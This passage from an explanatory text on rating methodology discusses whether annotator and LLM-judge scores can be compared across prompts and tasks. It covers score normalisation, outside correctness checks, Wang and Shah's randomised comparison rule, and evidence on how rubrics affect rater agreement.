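**Having the same models answer every prompt** can make ratings more comparable. Suppose several chatbots answer both prompts, and their rhymes average 3.5 while their medical answers average 2. If we assume the chatbots are equally good at both, the medical prompt must be harder, or annotators must mark it more strictly. The developer can then add 1.5 to the medical ratings. This gives a fairer comparison between a chatbot that answered only medical questions and one that wrote only rhymes, provided neither has a special talent for its own prompts.

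The assumption is much less reasonable for comparing the responses themselves. If today's chatbots really are worse at medicine than at rhymes, the correction hides that difference. The correction has the same effect as subtracting each prompt's average score, which led reward models to select worse responses.

The WMT data suggest that machine systems do badly on the same items. For English to Lithuanian in 2019, Knowles found that most systems scored well on some documents and badly on others, while human translations scored well on almost all of them. Human work might therefore be a steadier reference point. Licht and colleagues tried this by assuming that professional translations are equally good in every language. The correlation with the automatic measure rose from 0.80 to 0.83, a slightly smaller rise than with the shared English sentences. The equivalent assumption for prompts is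 that expert responses are equally good whatever the prompt, for example that a professional's birthday rhyme is as good as a doctor's answer about paracetamol.

**An outside criterion can make some ratings more comparable.** For some prompts, a developer can check responses by running code or comparing an answer with the correct one. If 80% of programs rated 3 pass their tests and 80% of mathematics solutions rated 4 have the right answer, she could treat a 3 for code as equal to a 4 for mathematics. This assumes that the two checks are equally strict, but one may be far more lenient than the other. It also makes the responses comparable only in how likely they are to be correct. A wrong dose matters more than a wrong answer to a puzzle, though both count as failures. The method can't be used for prompts that have no such check, such as a request for a rhyme.

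### What remains when the scales are unknown

These corrections all assume that annotators' scales differ in some simple way. Wang and Shah asked what happens without that assumption. Their paper quotes John Langford, a programme chair of a 2012 machine learning conference, who tried to normalise reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". One reason such corrections fail is that each reviewer scores only a few papers.

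Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, consider two items and two reviewers, each of whom rates one item. Each reviewer has her own scale, which can be distorted in any way so long as better items get higher scores. It might seem that the two scores then reveal nothing about which item is better, since a 9 from one reviewer could be worth a 3 from the other. But Wang and Shah prove that a simple rule always does better than guessing if a coin toss decides who rates which item. If the scores differ by *g*, the rule picks the higher-scoring item with probability

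$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{g}{1+g}\right)$$

For example, let the items have true values of 0.8 and 0.3. One reviewer reports the truth, and the other adds 1 to everything.

| | Lenient reviewer gets the better item | Lenient reviewer gets the worse item |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the better item | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Score of the worse item | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Gap between the scores | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the rule picks the better item | 80% | 33% |

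Always picking the higher score would be right in one case and wrong in the other, which is no better than guessing. The rule is right 57% of the time on average, because the gap is larger when the lenient reviewer has the better item, and the rule is more likely to pick the higher score when the gap is large. The randomness is necessary because Wang and Shah prove that no rule without it can beat guessing for every possible pair of scales. Even with many reviewers for each item, comparing the average scores doesn't guarantee better than 50%.

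The guarantee is weak, and the rule can be less accurate than picking the higher score when the scores are already comparable. In a simulation where one reviewer added 1 to every score, the rule cut the error rate by about 9%, from 50% to roughly 45%. When both reviewers reported the truth, it cut the error rate by only about 25%, while picking the higher score would have made no errors. The rule is therefore worth using only if a developer has little idea how her annotators' scales differ.

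The theorem doesn't extend to prompts, because it requires that either reviewer could have rated either item. If annotators use one scale for rhymes and another for medical answers, a coin toss can't assign the rhyme to the medical scale, because a response always comes with its prompt. Suppose the rhyme gets a 4 and the medical answer a 3. The rhyme may be better, or the medical answer may be better but annotators grade medical answers more strictly. A rule that picks the rhyme with probability *p* is right with probability *p* in the first case and 1 − *p* in the second, so it can't beat guessing in both. If the scale for each prompt can be anything, ratings show only how responses to the same prompt rank against each other.

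### Do written scale points help?

Rubrics are meant to prevent these problems by describing what each score means. Licht and colleagues defined in detail, with examples, how closely a translation has to match the original for each score. When judges used this scale instead of a plainer five-point one, their agreement rose from 0.34 to 0.43 for translations into English and from 0.52 to 0.67 for translations out of English, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The new scale had only four points in the published comparison, but a later study with five points confirmed the result.

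The gain was uneven. For translations into English, agreement on the new scale was 0.81 for Tamil but only 0.12 for Indonesian, compared with 0.50 for Indonesian on the plainer scale. The researchers introduced their shared English sentences because judges still applied the scores differently after training, especially when they worked on different languages.

Descriptions can also change how people use a scale without making them agree. In the 2022 WMT data, the slider had seven marks, four of them with descriptions ranging from "Nonsense/No meaning preserved" to "Perfect meaning and grammar". Some annotators kept close to the marks and others used the whole range. In earlier years the slider had five marks, and annotators who clustered their scores did so around those five. Knowles and Lo blame the instructions, which didn't explain whether people should use the space between marks.

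More recent studies give little reason to think that a rubric alone solves the problem, even within one task. The 15 people who rated summaries for OpenAI had training and a rubric for each criterion, but in the reanalysis by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, the raters' agreement was only 0.31 for coherence and 0.50 for accuracy. These figures are low partly because most summaries got high scores. For accuracy, two raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time.

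High agreement doesn't prove that a scale works. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, the nine AI models' answers about whether comments called for violence agreed well, at 0.76 on a similar measure. But the estimated thresholds between the five answers were out of order, so a higher answer did not reliably require a more hateful comment. The thresholds had also been out of order for people's answers to the genocide item, and the questionnaire's creators had reduced that item to two options.

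Agreement pooled across several tasks can be even more misleading. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students rate 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks covering tasks such as summarising, chatting and recognising toxic text. Each student rated every item on three scales, 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. With all the tasks pooled, the average of the 12 ratings was highly reliable on every scale, but Li and colleagues warn that pooled figures can hide large differences between tasks.

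Differences between tasks can inflate agreement between people, just as differences between prompts inflated GPT-5's overall correlation with the labels in Landesberg's test. Suppose two people each rate two summaries and two chatbot replies. The first person gives the summaries 1 and 2 and the replies 4 and 5, while the second gives the summaries 2 and 1 and the replies 5 and 4. They disagree about which summary is better and which reply is better, but the correlation over all four items is 0.8 because both scored the replies higher than the summaries. A developer who saw only that correlation might conclude that the rubric worked.

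None of these studies tested whether a 3 on one task is as good as a 3 on another, so the evidence that rubrics help is limited to agreement about the same items. Whether a rubric could also make scores comparable across tasks depends on what it describes. A developer could reasonably compare a rhyme and a medical answer on how fully each meets its request. A rubric about harm would separate the answer with the wrong dose from everything else, but nearly every rhyme would get the top score. If she used both rubrics, she would have two scores for each response and would still have to decide how to weigh them.
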